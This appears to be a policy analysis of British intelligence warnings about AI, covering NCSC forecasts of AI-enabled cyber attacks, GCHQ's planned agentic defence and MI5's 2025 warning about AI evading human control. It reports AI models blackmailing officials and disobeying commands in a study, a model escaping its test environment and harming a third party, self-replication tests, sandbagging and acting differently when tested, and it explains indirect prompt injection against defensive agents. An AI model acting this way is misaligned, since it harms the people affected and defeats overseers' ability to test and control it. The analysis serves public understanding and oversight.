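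The experiments measured opinions on policies, which is different from choosing a party, so the results don't mean that AI could swing a British election by 12.9 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises separate studies by Lin and others in the United States, Canada and Poland in which AI did persuade voters, again mainly with facts and evidence. But Hackenburg's participants were paid and typically talked for 14 minutes. A foreign state would have to get millions of voters to do the same without pay, while a rival campaign argued the other side. The finding is more worrying when applied to chatbots that people already choose to talk to every day.

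The 2024 election provides little evidence about this danger, because the viral fakes that year were mostly clips and pictures that people saw for a few seconds. The NCSC's warning about hyper-realistic bots was the official warning from 2023 that came closest to describing it.

In his October 2026 threat update, McCallum listed tailoring propaganda to individuals as one misuse of AI. The evidence is mixed on whether tailoring makes propaganda more persuasive. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Matz and others found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others found only small gains. If the 2025 study is right, a propagandist would do better to give everyone more facts, or claims that sound like facts, than to tailor messages to each voter.

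McCallum was much less alarmed by Russia's existing trolls. Two days before the speech, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had said that Russia interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which Moscow denies. When journalists asked McCallum about this, he said that Russian media such as Russia Today "came in pretty strongly" around the referendum and that trolls and bots had been active, according to NDTV's *Iran, Russia, AI, Terrorists*. But he called Russian online trolling comparatively unimpressive and worried about making the trolls look "10ft tall". He confirmed that Russia had been active but did not suggest that it had decided the vote. Much of the coverage of deepfakes before the 2024 election had not distinguished between such activity and its effect on the result.

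## GCHQ's forecasts of AI-enabled cyber attacks, 2024 to 2026

The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, warned about fabricated election content in 2023, but it has forecast AI-enabled hacking in much more detail. It published assessments in January 2024, May 2025 and November 2026. Outsiders can check these more easily than a speech because they tie judgements to dates and to the probability yardstick. The NCSC mainly predicted that AI would make familiar kinds of attack faster and more common. That is probably right, but its incident figures don't show how much difference AI has made. Its judgement that fully automated attacks were unlikely before 2027 has looked weaker since April 2026.

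### How AI speeds up an attack

A *vulnerability* is a weakness in a computer system, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of it. When a software company learns of a vulnerability, it normally publishes a fix, called a patch, which every user then has to install. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw, then write an exploit and search the internet for systems that still lack the patch.

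A language model can read code far faster than a person, suggest where it might fail, write a program to test the idea, and use the error messages to try again. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that this kind of work would be the most significant AI development in cyber security.

If a hospital needs 14 days to test and install a patch, and attackers need ten days to produce a working exploit, the hospital is exposed for four days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for 13 days. These numbers are illustrative, but the NCSC wrote in 2025 that the real gap between disclosure and exploitation had already "shrunk to days".

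A *zero-day* is a vulnerability for which no patch exists, usually because the software's maker doesn't know about it. With zero-days, AI helps attackers mainly by finding flaws that people have missed. Old equipment that its maker no longer supports has a similar problem, since it won't be patched. AI probably affects attacks on this equipment by making them cheaper. A skilled hacker might not have spent a week attacking a small water company's twenty-year-old controller, but a criminal might use a cheap model to try.

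Horne made roughly this argument in November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, he said the danger came from long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit "at a scale that was once unimaginable", rather than from new methods of attack.

Defenders can use the same tools. The NCSC's Project DROMOS uses frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in government code, and its pilot found hundreds of potential issues, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology industry's trade body, techUK. People still have to check which of these are real and fix them, and users aren't protected until they install the fixes. In 2025 the NCSC also saw only a "remote chance", meaning 5% at most, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. It therefore expected a divide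 between organisations that keep up and a large number that don't.

### The assessments of 2024 and 2025

NCSC's central forecast in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. NCSC expected AI to improve existing techniques and to help some attackers more than others. Novices would gain most from AI that writes phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or installing malicious software. NCSC called this a "significant uplift", though from a low base. It saw only a realistic possibility that even the most capable states would gain much help with writing malware and exploits. It expected AI to give little or no help with moving through a network after breaking in.

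The analysts also assumed there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", meaning AI advanced enough to transform society, and warned that one could have serious implications for malware and zero-day exploits. The "almost certainly" in their forecast therefore applied only if no such breakthrough occurred.

By May 2025 the emphasis of the forecasts had moved from phishing to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Pat McFadden, a senior minister, presented the new intelligence assessment at CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference. According to Tech Monitor, he said the government was declassifying it and that it showed AI "is going to" make attacks more frequent and intense. He left out the probability, which made little difference because the analysts had written "almost certainly".

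GCHQ judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled hackers would have to stay involved. But it expected attackers to keep experimenting with automating parts of the process, and warned that "technical surprise is likely".

### Claude Mythos Preview and the official response

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic revealed a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*, given on 22 April, Jarvis (2026) said that in testing the model had "autonomously found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities across major operating systems". He said some of the flaws were critical, and that human experts and automated tools had missed them for more than two decades.

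The NCSC had singled out this stage of an attack a year earlier, and Mythos had apparently carried it out without a skilled person guiding each step. But Jarvis didn't say who had run the tests, or how many of the thousands of flaws an attacker could use. He said AISI had also tested Mythos but gave none of its results, so we can't tell from his speech whether the government's own testers found the same thing. Finding flaws is also only one part of an attack. To test whether a model can carry out a whole attack, researchers would have to put it in a realistic network, ideally with defenders who fight back, and measure how often it reaches its target.

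The government's response was partly about basic security. The week before, Jarvis and the Science Secretary had published a letter urging businesses to take specific security steps. At the conference, Jarvis announced £90 million for cyber resilience, including practical help for small and medium-sized businesses, and a pledge for companies to sign. Signatories would make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free Early Warning service and require suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections. Infosecurity Magazine reported that more than 230 businesses had signed by November. These measures address old weaknesses that a model like Mythos makes easier to find, though they would have made sense without it.

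Jarvis also said Britain would need AI defences that find and deal with vulnerabilities in critical networks faster than people can. He asked frontier AI companies to develop them with the government, as he thought buying their commercial products would not be enough. Asking for help from companies whose models had made the problem more urgent is awkward but hard to avoid, since they have the most capable systems.

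Horne described a "perfect storm" of geopolitical tension and fast technological change at the same conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances*. The NCSC was using even stronger language about AI by December, when it published the post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

### How the forecasts have fared

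The table also includes the forecasts that Horne and the NCSC made in June and November 2026. The last column gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Date | Forecast | Period | Probability word | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of cyber attacks | Two years | Almost certainly | Serious incidents rose, but AI's part is unknown |
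| January 2024 | Criminals' use of AI contributes to the global ransomware threat | Two years | Likely | Plausible, but too vague to score |
| May 2025 | AI further shortens the time between disclosure and exploitation | By 2027 | Almost certainly | Probably right, given what Mythos can do |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks | To 2027 | Unlikely | In doubt since Mythos |
| May 2025 | Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences lag | By 2027 | Realistic possibility | Officials increasingly speak as if this is happening |
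| June 2026 | Attackers use AI on known flaws in old infrastructure technology, at scale | By 2028 | "Likely" or "highly likely" (accounts differ) | Too early to judge |
| November 2026 | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | By 2028 | Highly likely | Too early to judge |
| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations | By 2028 | Highly likely | Too early to judge |

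In January 2024 the NCSC suggested checking its main forecast by watching for more numerous, complex and damaging attacks, which it said "will indicate" that attackers have managed to harness AI. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons, such as a war or a new criminal gang. By the same logic, a fall in attacks would suggest that hackers had stopped using AI, which hardly anyone would conclude.

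The forecast that fully automated attacks were unlikely before 2027 is hard to refute. "Unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance, so even a clear case before then would not prove the analysts wrong. Their reasoning is easier to challenge. They thought skilled people would have to stay involved, but a model that finds serious flaws by itself reduces the need for skill.

The probability in the June forecast is uncertain because accounts of it differ. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), a summary of Horne's lecture there, uses "likely", whereas Infosecurity Magazine reported "highly likely". In November, techUK softened the NCSC's "highly likely" ransomware forecast to "likely". The ranges for these two terms don't overlap on the yardstick, but people who summarise these documents seem to treat the terms as interchangeable.

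### What "within two years" meant

On 3 November 2026 the NCSC published its annual review together with *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), its assessment of AI-enabled threats to 2028. The headline of its press release, *Cyber chief* (2026), was that the UK is "facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The review's forecast is narrower. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC thought it "highly likely" that by 2028 at least one ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure would involve AI-powered malware. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's files or threaten to publish them, and demand money.

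The headline leaves out the probability, which allowed a 10% to 20% chance that no such attack happens. It also changes one ransomware attack to "attacks" in general. The dates don't quite match either. "By 2028" gives attackers 14 months if it means before that year begins, or almost 26 if it includes all of 2028.

Still, the headline is less exaggerated than it may look. An AI-powered ransomware attack on a hospital is one kind of AI-powered attack on infrastructure, so the broader event must be at least as probable. The NCSC also thought it highly likely that hostile states would be using AI routinely by then. Some of the press went further. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* warned of "repeated" attacks, "probably" by hostile states, though the ransomware forecast concerned criminals who want money.

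An earlier headline changed the meaning more. In January 2024 the NCSC announced its assessment under the title *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, but the analysts had written that AI would "likely contribute" to that threat. AI could contribute even if the overall threat fell, for instance because the police had broken up the biggest gangs.

It may be hard to tell in 2028 whether the newest forecast came true. "AI-powered malware" could mean software that consults an AI model while it runs, or any malware that a criminal wrote with a chatbot's help. By the looser definition, it may already exist, because the NCSC said in 2024 that ransomware groups were using AI for coding. Investigators also can't always tell who or what wrote a piece of malware.

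A forecast like this can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. *Richard Horne's speech at the NCSC Annual Review 2026 launch* (Horne, 2026) opens with a woman running for a Tube train, whose life goes one of two ways depending on whether she catches it. Horne wanted organisations to replace the old technology that makes attacks easy. If enough of them do, the predicted attack may never happen, but the warning will still have been useful.

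### What the incident figures can show

In his RUSI lecture on 17 June 2026, Horne said the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem" in the year to May. The NCSC believed around 75% of them were linked to states. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) made a stronger claim in its opening, that states were "responsible" for three quarters of the attacks.

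RUSI's account of the lecture does not give the share of incidents that involved AI. The 75% is a judgement about who was behind the incidents, and state hackers may or may not use AI. It also covers only infrastructure incidents serious or unusual enough to involve the NCSC. Tabahriti (2026) reported from Horne's April speech that criminal threats such as ransomware remained the most common risk for organisations in general.

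This figure is separate from the 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the NCSC's 2025 review. Those were the incidents, out of 429 the NCSC handled, that fell into the top three categories of its severity scale, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. Jarvis said this was more than double the number the year before. The increase appears to support the 2024 forecast, but the figure doesn't show whether AI played any part in it.

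The number then fell sharply. From September 2025 to August 2026 the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents, among 337 that needed its support. The reason for the fall is unclear, and the figure is hard to reconcile with Horne's statement at CYBERUK in April that the NCSC was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate, the NCSC would have handled more than 130 between the start of September and the day of his speech, which is already more than the 80 it counted for the full year.

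His average may have come from an earlier period, or the NCSC may have later tightened its definition. The NCSC rated 24% of the incidents it handled as nationally significant, down from 48%, which would fit a stricter definition but doesn't prove one. Until the NCSC explains the change, the fall isn't reliable evidence that Britain has become safer.

When Horne launched the review containing this lower figure, he warned of "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The warning is consistent with the lower figure, since incidents can rise after a fall. "Real prospect" isn't one of the yardstick's terms, however. If the NCSC has changed its definition, the next total also won't be comparable with the record of 204.

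In the review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited internet-facing software, sent phishing messages, misused genuine accounts or exploited remote access services. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) quotes security executives who take this to mean that AI is speeding up an old problem. They may be right, but the 88% figure can't show it, because a phishing email written by AI still counts as phishing. The figure would be much the same whether AI had helped with none of these attacks or most of them.

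The NCSC could record for each incident whether investigators found signs that the attacker used AI. These might include chatbot prompts left in the attacker's code, records from an AI company, or an attack too fast for any human team. The count would miss many cases, but it would provide a minimum figure to compare with the forecasts.

### Keast-Butler's lecture at Bletchley Park

At Bletchley Park on 27 May 2026, about five weeks after the CYBERUK speeches, Keast-Butler called AI "an unstoppable force with great opportunity" and also "a force with risks". According to LBC, she said frontier AI was "rapidly unearthing the fault lines" in technology that society relies on every day. She didn't name Mythos in that passage, but its discoveries fit the description well.

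"Unstoppable" most naturally means that AI will keep advancing and spreading whatever Britain does, so the country can only choose how to use AI and defend against it. As a claim about the world this is too strong, since governments can restrict who gets access to a particular model and companies can delay releasing one. It is still a reasonable view for the head of an agency that can't control what companies in California or China build. Her conclusion that organisations should fix their security holds even if there is only a fair chance that attackers will have better AI next year.

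She also said AI's growing autonomy created "an intergenerational duty to harness and secure it for good". In the passages LBC quotes, she doesn't say whether she meant misuse or loss of control, but most of the lecture's examples concerned hostile states, so misuse seems to have been her main worry.

Keast-Butler said there was a "narrowing window for the UK and allies to stay ahead" and called China a science and technology superpower. She also said the risk of miscalculation was as high as she had seen in three decades of national security work, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Texas broadcaster KSAT. She accused Russia of stepping up its daily activity against Britain and Europe "from the seabed to cyberspace". Neither LBC nor KSAT reports her giving an example of a Russian operation that used AI.

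The word "stay" implies that Britain and its allies were ahead, but she did not say how large the lead was or how fast it was shrinking. The NCSC gave some detail in its later review. China has made significant progress in AI, although its home-grown chips lag behind. The NCSC judged it the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure. Russian hackers were adapting and retraining open-source models, which anyone can download, instead of developing their own, ITPro reported.

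The Russian case suggests that a lead in AI gives only limited protection. Even if Britain's allies had the best models in the world, a hospital with unpatched software would still be vulnerable to a Russian group using a free model a year behind them. The lead helps if defenders use it to find and fix the hospital's flaws first. Keast-Butler seems to have understood this, because she spent much of the lecture urging businesses and households to act, and asked them to make cyber security "10 times more urgent".

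### The planned defence system and its five-year timetable

The lecture's main announcement was a plan for a national defence system. Keast-Butler said GCHQ had developed a blueprint in the past few months that would "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence". According to briefing details in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Chief Urges Action as AI Reshapes Cyber Threats*, AI agents would detect and flag threats to critical infrastructure, airlines and telecoms companies, and officials expected the system to be operational within five years.

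Jon Abbott, chief executive of the security company ThreatAware, told the magazine that the five-year horizon was startling. He expected frontier models to be finding and exploiting gaps at machine speed long before any shield was ready. He advised closing any gaps in basic controls now, including software that watches computers for signs of attack, filters on web traffic, and a second proof of identity at login. Abbott works in the industry that sells such protection, but the dates support him, since five years from the lecture is 2031 and the NCSC's forecasts of AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure run only to 2028.

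Infosecurity Magazine printed no reply from GCHQ, but the government's later plans partly address his point. In October 2026 ministers announced £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", including £25 million for British companies working on AI and cyber security. This appears to be the system that Keast-Butler described. techUK describes it as a five-year programme to build automated defence on a national scale, in which the NCSC supplies the central platform and data and industry builds the tools. If the work comes in phases, some of it could protect networks well before 2031, though techUK's summary gives no date for the first working part.

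Ministers also announced £70 million for a centre to identify vulnerabilities across infrastructure and the economy, which may help sooner. They announced another £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to monitor and respond to what Infosecurity Magazine called "uncontrolled AI bots". This suggests the government was by then preparing for AI agents that nobody is directing, as well as for hostile states that use them.

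How much the system helps will depend on what its agents may do without permission. According to the briefing, they would "detect and flag" threats, which leaves the response to people. Patricia Titus of the security company Abnormal AI welcomed the lecture, arguing that "human-speed defenses" can't stop machine-speed attacks. If she is right, flagging alone may be too slow. Jarvis had spoken in April of systems that would address vulnerabilities autonomously. But an agent allowed to disconnect computers could disconnect the wrong one. In an office this would cause an afternoon's lost work, but at a power station or an airport the false alarm could do as much damage as an attack.

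The agents would also be a target. In 2025 the NCSC warned that attackers would almost certainly exploit AI systems connected to company data and industrial equipment. One method is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI will read. A defensive agent has to read suspicious emails, files and network records, many of them written by attackers. If one contains an instruction to ignore a certain address, and the agent follows it, the system could let the attacker in. The system's builders would need to limit what each agent can change and check its decisions separately, and both precautions would reduce the speed that makes the system worth building.

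## MI5's October 2025 warning about AI that evades human control

In his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, McCallum raised the danger that AI systems could escape human control. This may involve no attacker, whereas the NCSC's forecasts are about people who use AI to attack. McCallum spent only about 150 words on the subject and gave no date, probability or example. The warning was still a departure for MI5, whose Director General had mostly described AI as a useful tool.

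### AI in MI5's earlier speeches

McCallum had spent part of his time since 2018 on new technology, including AI. When he met journalists in October 2020, he was enthusiastic about how AI could help investigators. The police could hold a suspect for 14 days, the BBC reported, and the suspect's devices might contain terabytes of data. AI could quickly pick out photographs of guns or Islamic State flags, translate long texts, and save officers from watching hours of covert footage of a closed door. "AI has massive applicability for our business," he said. HSToday's summary of his address includes only a general remark that technology often helps terrorists but can also tilt the odds in MI5's favour. He may have brought up AI only in conversation with the reporters.

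He didn't mention AI in his July 2021 update, according to MI5's text. He expected to say more about science and technology in the months ahead, because they gave MI5 its edge and were "opening up new vulnerabilities in our society". He ended by saying that none of the threats he had described could destroy "life as we know it in the UK".

McCallum again didn't name AI in the following year's speech, published in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022). He praised a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute and said MI5 valued data scientists just as it valued the officers who run agents. When MI5 announced that partnership, it presented AI as a way to identify and reduce threats. McCallum also spoke of AI as a tool in October 2024, when he said his teams used it to detect threats among "an avalanche of information", according to techUK's *MI5 Director General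 gives latest threat update* (2024).

His warnings at Stanford in 2023 about stolen research and deepfakes were the main exception, but both threats came from people who could be caught.

### The wording of the October 2025 passage

McCallum turned to AI about three quarters of the way through the 2025 speech, after terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, and introduced it as "one last risk I can't ignore". The AI passage takes up about 290 of the roughly 2,750 words in the text from the Hull & Humber Chamber, and about half of it is on autonomous AI. He cited no cases involving autonomous AI, but gave it almost as much space as Iran, which got about 180 words and which he linked to more than twenty potentially lethal plots in a year.

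He began with misuse. Would-be terrorists "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance of targets, he said, and states use it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. He then turned to the benefits, including MI5's use of AI to search images and messages.

He then said that MI5 had spent more than a century out-innovating "our human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries" and now also needed to "scope out the next frontier". By this he meant "potential future risks" from autonomous AI that "may evade human oversight and control".

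The words "potential", "future" and "may" weaken McCallum's claim to one about a danger that might exist later, from systems that might escape. He asserted without such hedges that MI5 should think about the danger now, though he put this indirectly, saying that "you would expect" MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be thinking deeply about it. He ended the passage more directly, with "We're on the case", but didn't mention a team, a budget or a programme. He also didn't name a company or an AI model, or use any term from the probability yardstick.

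In a briefing for a debate on the speech, the House of Lords Library distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people stop supervising a system properly, perhaps because it works too fast for them, they trust it too much, or competitors have automated the same job. Active loss of control happens when the system itself undermines human control. AI that evades human control, which McCallum warned about, is in the active category. He didn't discuss the passive kind, which needs much less advanced AI and can begin when an analyst stops checking the software's recommendations.

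He promised to choose his words carefully because of "the risk of hype and scare-mongering", and said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". It isn't clear whether he was ruling out an AI that hates people, an AI that kills everyone, or only the idea that either was about to happen. He also called himself "on the whole, a tech optimist". AISI was less restrained two months later. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a member of the House of Lords read out a passage in which AISI said unintended behaviour could in the worst case lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

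### A threat that means no harm

McCallum said that AI "may never 'mean' us harm", but that it would be "reckless" to disregard the damage it could do anyway. This differs from the way security services normally think about threats.

Security services usually ask whether an adversary has both the capability and the intent to do harm. If either is missing, the threat is low. In 2022, McCallum said that the "intent and capability" of overseas terrorist groups varied. France has nuclear weapons that could destroy London, but it has no intent to do so, so MI5 can focus elsewhere. A teenager who wants to blow up a station but can't build a bomb is less dangerous than one who can.

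That test would miss a very capable AI system that does harm while pursuing an ordinary goal, with no wish to hurt anyone. The House of Lords Library describes a study by Aengus Lynch and others in which researchers gave autonomous AI models harmless business goals inside a fictional company. Under pressure, some models blackmailed officials, leaked sensitive information and disobeyed commands. People can argue about whether a model that writes a blackmail note intends anything, but the note creates the same problem for the official who receives it.

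It is more useful to ask how often an AI system behaves harmfully in a given situation. In one respect this is easier to answer than a question about a terrorist's intentions, because testers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so good behaviour in testing doesn't prove that it is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists changing behaviour when a test is detected among the warning signs, along with hiding reasoning and getting round attempts to shut the model down.

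Many of MI5's usual methods also depend on the threat being a person with motives. An officer can recruit a plotter's friend, and the prospect of prison may deter the plotter, but neither is much use against software. In his 2021 update, McCallum said the response to state threats had two parts, going after the source and making the country a harder target. For an escaped AI system, going after the source might mean getting the developer or a data centre to switch it off, which could be difficult if the system has copied itself elsewhere. Making the country a harder target works much as before, since a strong password keeps out an intruder whatever its motives.

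In 2026, an AI model broke out of its test environment and harmed a third party. Researchers had set it and other models hacking tasks with reduced safeguards. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that public concern was "somewhat misplaced". He called the episode "specification gaming", in which a system scores well on a task by a route its designers didn't want, and said it was "not an AI deciding to go 'rogue'". He meant this partly as reassurance, but it supports McCallum's point, because the model did harm even though, on Gkoutzis's account, it had no hostile purpose.

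### How the warning changed in the retelling

The more cautious reports kept McCallum's caveats. Michael Holden of Reuters wrote that AI acting without human control "could one day pose a security threat", and said in the same sentence that McCallum was not predicting doom. Holden later mentioned the "Terminator" films, but in connection with warnings from technology leaders. Insurance Journal carried his story under an accurate headline, *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025).

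Other reports made stronger claims than McCallum did. The full headline of Protothema's *Warning from British intelligence on AI* (2025) continued "It can escape human oversight and control", but McCallum had described this as a future possibility. *MI5 Director General issues latest threat update*, a summary by the industry body techUK, reported "a significant rise" in states' exploitation of AI. McCallum had said that states exploit AI, but not that this was increasing.

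The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI* opened by reporting that British spies "have begun work on tackling the potential risk posed by rogue" AI systems. McCallum's statement "We're on the case" partly supports this. But "tackling" suggests an operation, while McCallum had described only thinking. "Rogue" suggests a disobedient or malicious machine, which fits poorly with his remark that AI may never mean harm.

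"Begun" is also doubtful, because he didn't say when MI5 had started. It was new in October for the head of MI5 to join in, but other parts of government had been working on the problem for some time. Britain and the other countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit had signed a declaration about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". By March 2025 AISI had described separate teams for keeping AI systems under control and for aligning them with human intentions. In July 2025 the research organisation RAND had published a government-commissioned report on preparing for loss-of-control incidents.

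Much of the press treated AI as a minor part of the speech. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* gave it one sentence. The article reported that McCallum had changed the speech to reflect a recent attack on a Manchester synagogue and the collapse of a China spy case, which also came up in questions afterwards. Interest in stories about runaway AI grew later. In August 2026 Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, complained in *Control, ownership, perspective* that "we seem to love to marvel at the capabilities of supposedly 'rogue' AI". He was objecting to coverage that passed over the duller lessons of a testing incident.

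### What the tests showed in 2025

McCallum offered no evidence that AI systems might escape human control, but AISI was measuring some of the skills they would need to do so. AISI published the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, two months after the speech. Some of the results came from the third quarter of the year, so government testers may have had them when he spoke, but it isn't public whether he had seen them.

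One of these skills is self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself onto other computers. It matters because people could then switch off the original machine without stopping the system. AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench that divides the job into four parts:

- getting hold of the model's own weights
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing itself on new computers
- keeping its access to them and avoiding human control for a long period

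AISI tested five leading models and found that they were best at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves elsewhere and keep their access. Success rates on simplified self-replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI also found that models had become better at working alone. They could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

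A real escape needs every stage to work, so a 60% score on such tests doesn't mean that a model would escape six times out of ten. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model succeeds 80% of the time at getting its weights, 90% at finding resources, 30% at installing itself and 20% at staying hidden. Its average score is 55%, but if the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is about 4%, even if nobody tries to stop it. The danger could also grow quickly. If the two weak stages improved to 80%, the chance would be about 46%.

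AISI said that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to unprompted. The second caveat matters most for a warning about evasion, because most of the tests measured what a model can do when asked. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised the conclusion that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real world conditions". The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), also stressed that these were "controlled tests, not real-world use".

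AISI also looked at *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test so that testers underestimate a model's abilities. Some models could do this when told to. If a model did this without being told, all the other results would be less reliable, because a low score for self-replication might mean either that the model couldn't self-replicate or that it had failed on purpose.

The House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems could not yet undermine human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, this would become a significant danger. McCallum's phrase "potential future risks" fairly described that position, but the claim "It can escape" was wrong. The evidence would also have supported a slightly stronger statement from McCallum, that some of the skills AI would need to undermine human control were improving fast.

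### Alarm and scepticism in the House of Lords

The most detailed public response to the speech came from politicians, some of whom had help from campaigners and researchers. On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords held a short debate on the speech, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, called the debate. He prepared his own speech with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence (hypothetical AI that would outdo humans at every mental task).

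Fairfax kept the words "potential future" when he quoted McCallum's warning in his written question, but left them out of his speech. He then asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, stop anyone from developing it in Britain and promote an international ban. McCallum hadn't mentioned superintelligence, extinction or a ban, so Fairfax was using his warning to support much bigger claims. Fairfax also recommended the film *Ex Machina*, in which, as he described it, the AI does not let anyone pull the plug. Baroness Cass agreed with nearly everything he said, but feared that his five-year window for action was too optimistic. Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

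Other peers thought the greater dangers lay elsewhere. Baroness Bennett, a Green, saw "a great deal of hype" about human-level AI and was more worried about relying on computer systems that need electricity and data connections. A power cut in Berlin that week had hit 45,000 households and four hospitals. Baroness Foster brought up unregulated AI teddy bears that talk. But she also took up McCallum's point about intent, arguing that unintentional or reckless harm may be harder to detect, and therefore to regulate, than deliberate harm.

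Baroness Kidron made the best case against McCallum's framing of the problem. She said AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which nobody is responsible, can see clearly or can intervene in time, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Her example of dependence was a £240 million contract that the Ministry of Defence had just given the American company Palantir for support with operational decisions. She was describing passive loss of control, which McCallum left out. That problem doesn't depend on any forecast about AI, and ministers can do something about it through the contracts they sign. But her explanation is too sweeping, because the models in the blackmail study disobeyed people who were trying to supervise them.

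About 95% of the speech was on other subjects, and McCallum put misuse before autonomy, so it would be unfair to say that the speech distracted people from present harms. That complaint applies better to some of the debate that followed. Some proposals would help with both present harms and loss of control. In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, called for compulsory tests before developers release general-purpose AI, and for powers for regulators to intervene when a model poses a serious risk. Those measures could apply to a chatbot that harms children as well as to one that resists shutdown.

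Ministers agreed with McCallum but promised nothing new. Lord Hanson of the Home Office wrote on 5 November 2025 that AI's "misuse or loss of control poses serious risks", and mentioned work with the intelligence services, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In late January 2026, after a minister had said that AISI's findings would inform the existing regulators, the Labour peer Lord Hunt raised the MI5 warning again (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

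### Whether this is a job for MI5

AISI already had the main responsibility for studying loss of control. In December 2025, Baroness Lloyd, a government minister, said its role was to build the evidence on such risks so that the government could understand them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). McCallum named AISI alongside MI5 and GCHQ and didn't claim that MI5 should lead.

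MI5 has some relevant experience. If an escaped AI system broke into a British company, the company would at first see only an intruder, which might be a Russian spy, a criminal or a program that nobody was directing. Working out which it was would be close to what MI5 and the NCSC already do. The NCSC was also working with AISI by then, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

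The warning signs are also familiar from counter-intelligence, where officers look for trusted employees who behave well when watched and copy secrets when unobserved. Lynch and colleagues called the models in their blackmail study potential "insider threats". The Institute for Security and Technology borrows more directly from intelligence work, proposing a scale of five warning levels for loss of control. At level zero, nobody has seen any sign of trouble in research, testing or use. Analysts use such scales to decide in advance which signs would be serious, so that they don't explain each one away as it appears.

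But MI5 would have to take people off other work. In late 2024 McCallum said that MI5 had made "uncomfortable choices" with its "finite" resources and had pared back counter-terrorism because of hostile states, according to MCAC's *MI5 forced to ‘pare back’ counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024). In 2021 he had said that every decision to investigate one thing is in effect "a decision not to investigate" another. In 2025 MI5 was running near-record numbers of terrorism investigations, and the number of people under investigation for state threats had risen by 35% in a year. It would be hard to justify moving many officers from those cases to a risk that had not yet produced a case.

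MI5 also has little power over the companies that build the most capable models, since most of them are American. RAND advised that developers do much of the practical work, by preparing ways to contain a system and rules for raising the alarm. MI5's secrecy is another drawback, because outsiders might have to take its word if it said it had detected an AI system evading control, whereas AISI can publish its tests for other scientists to criticise.

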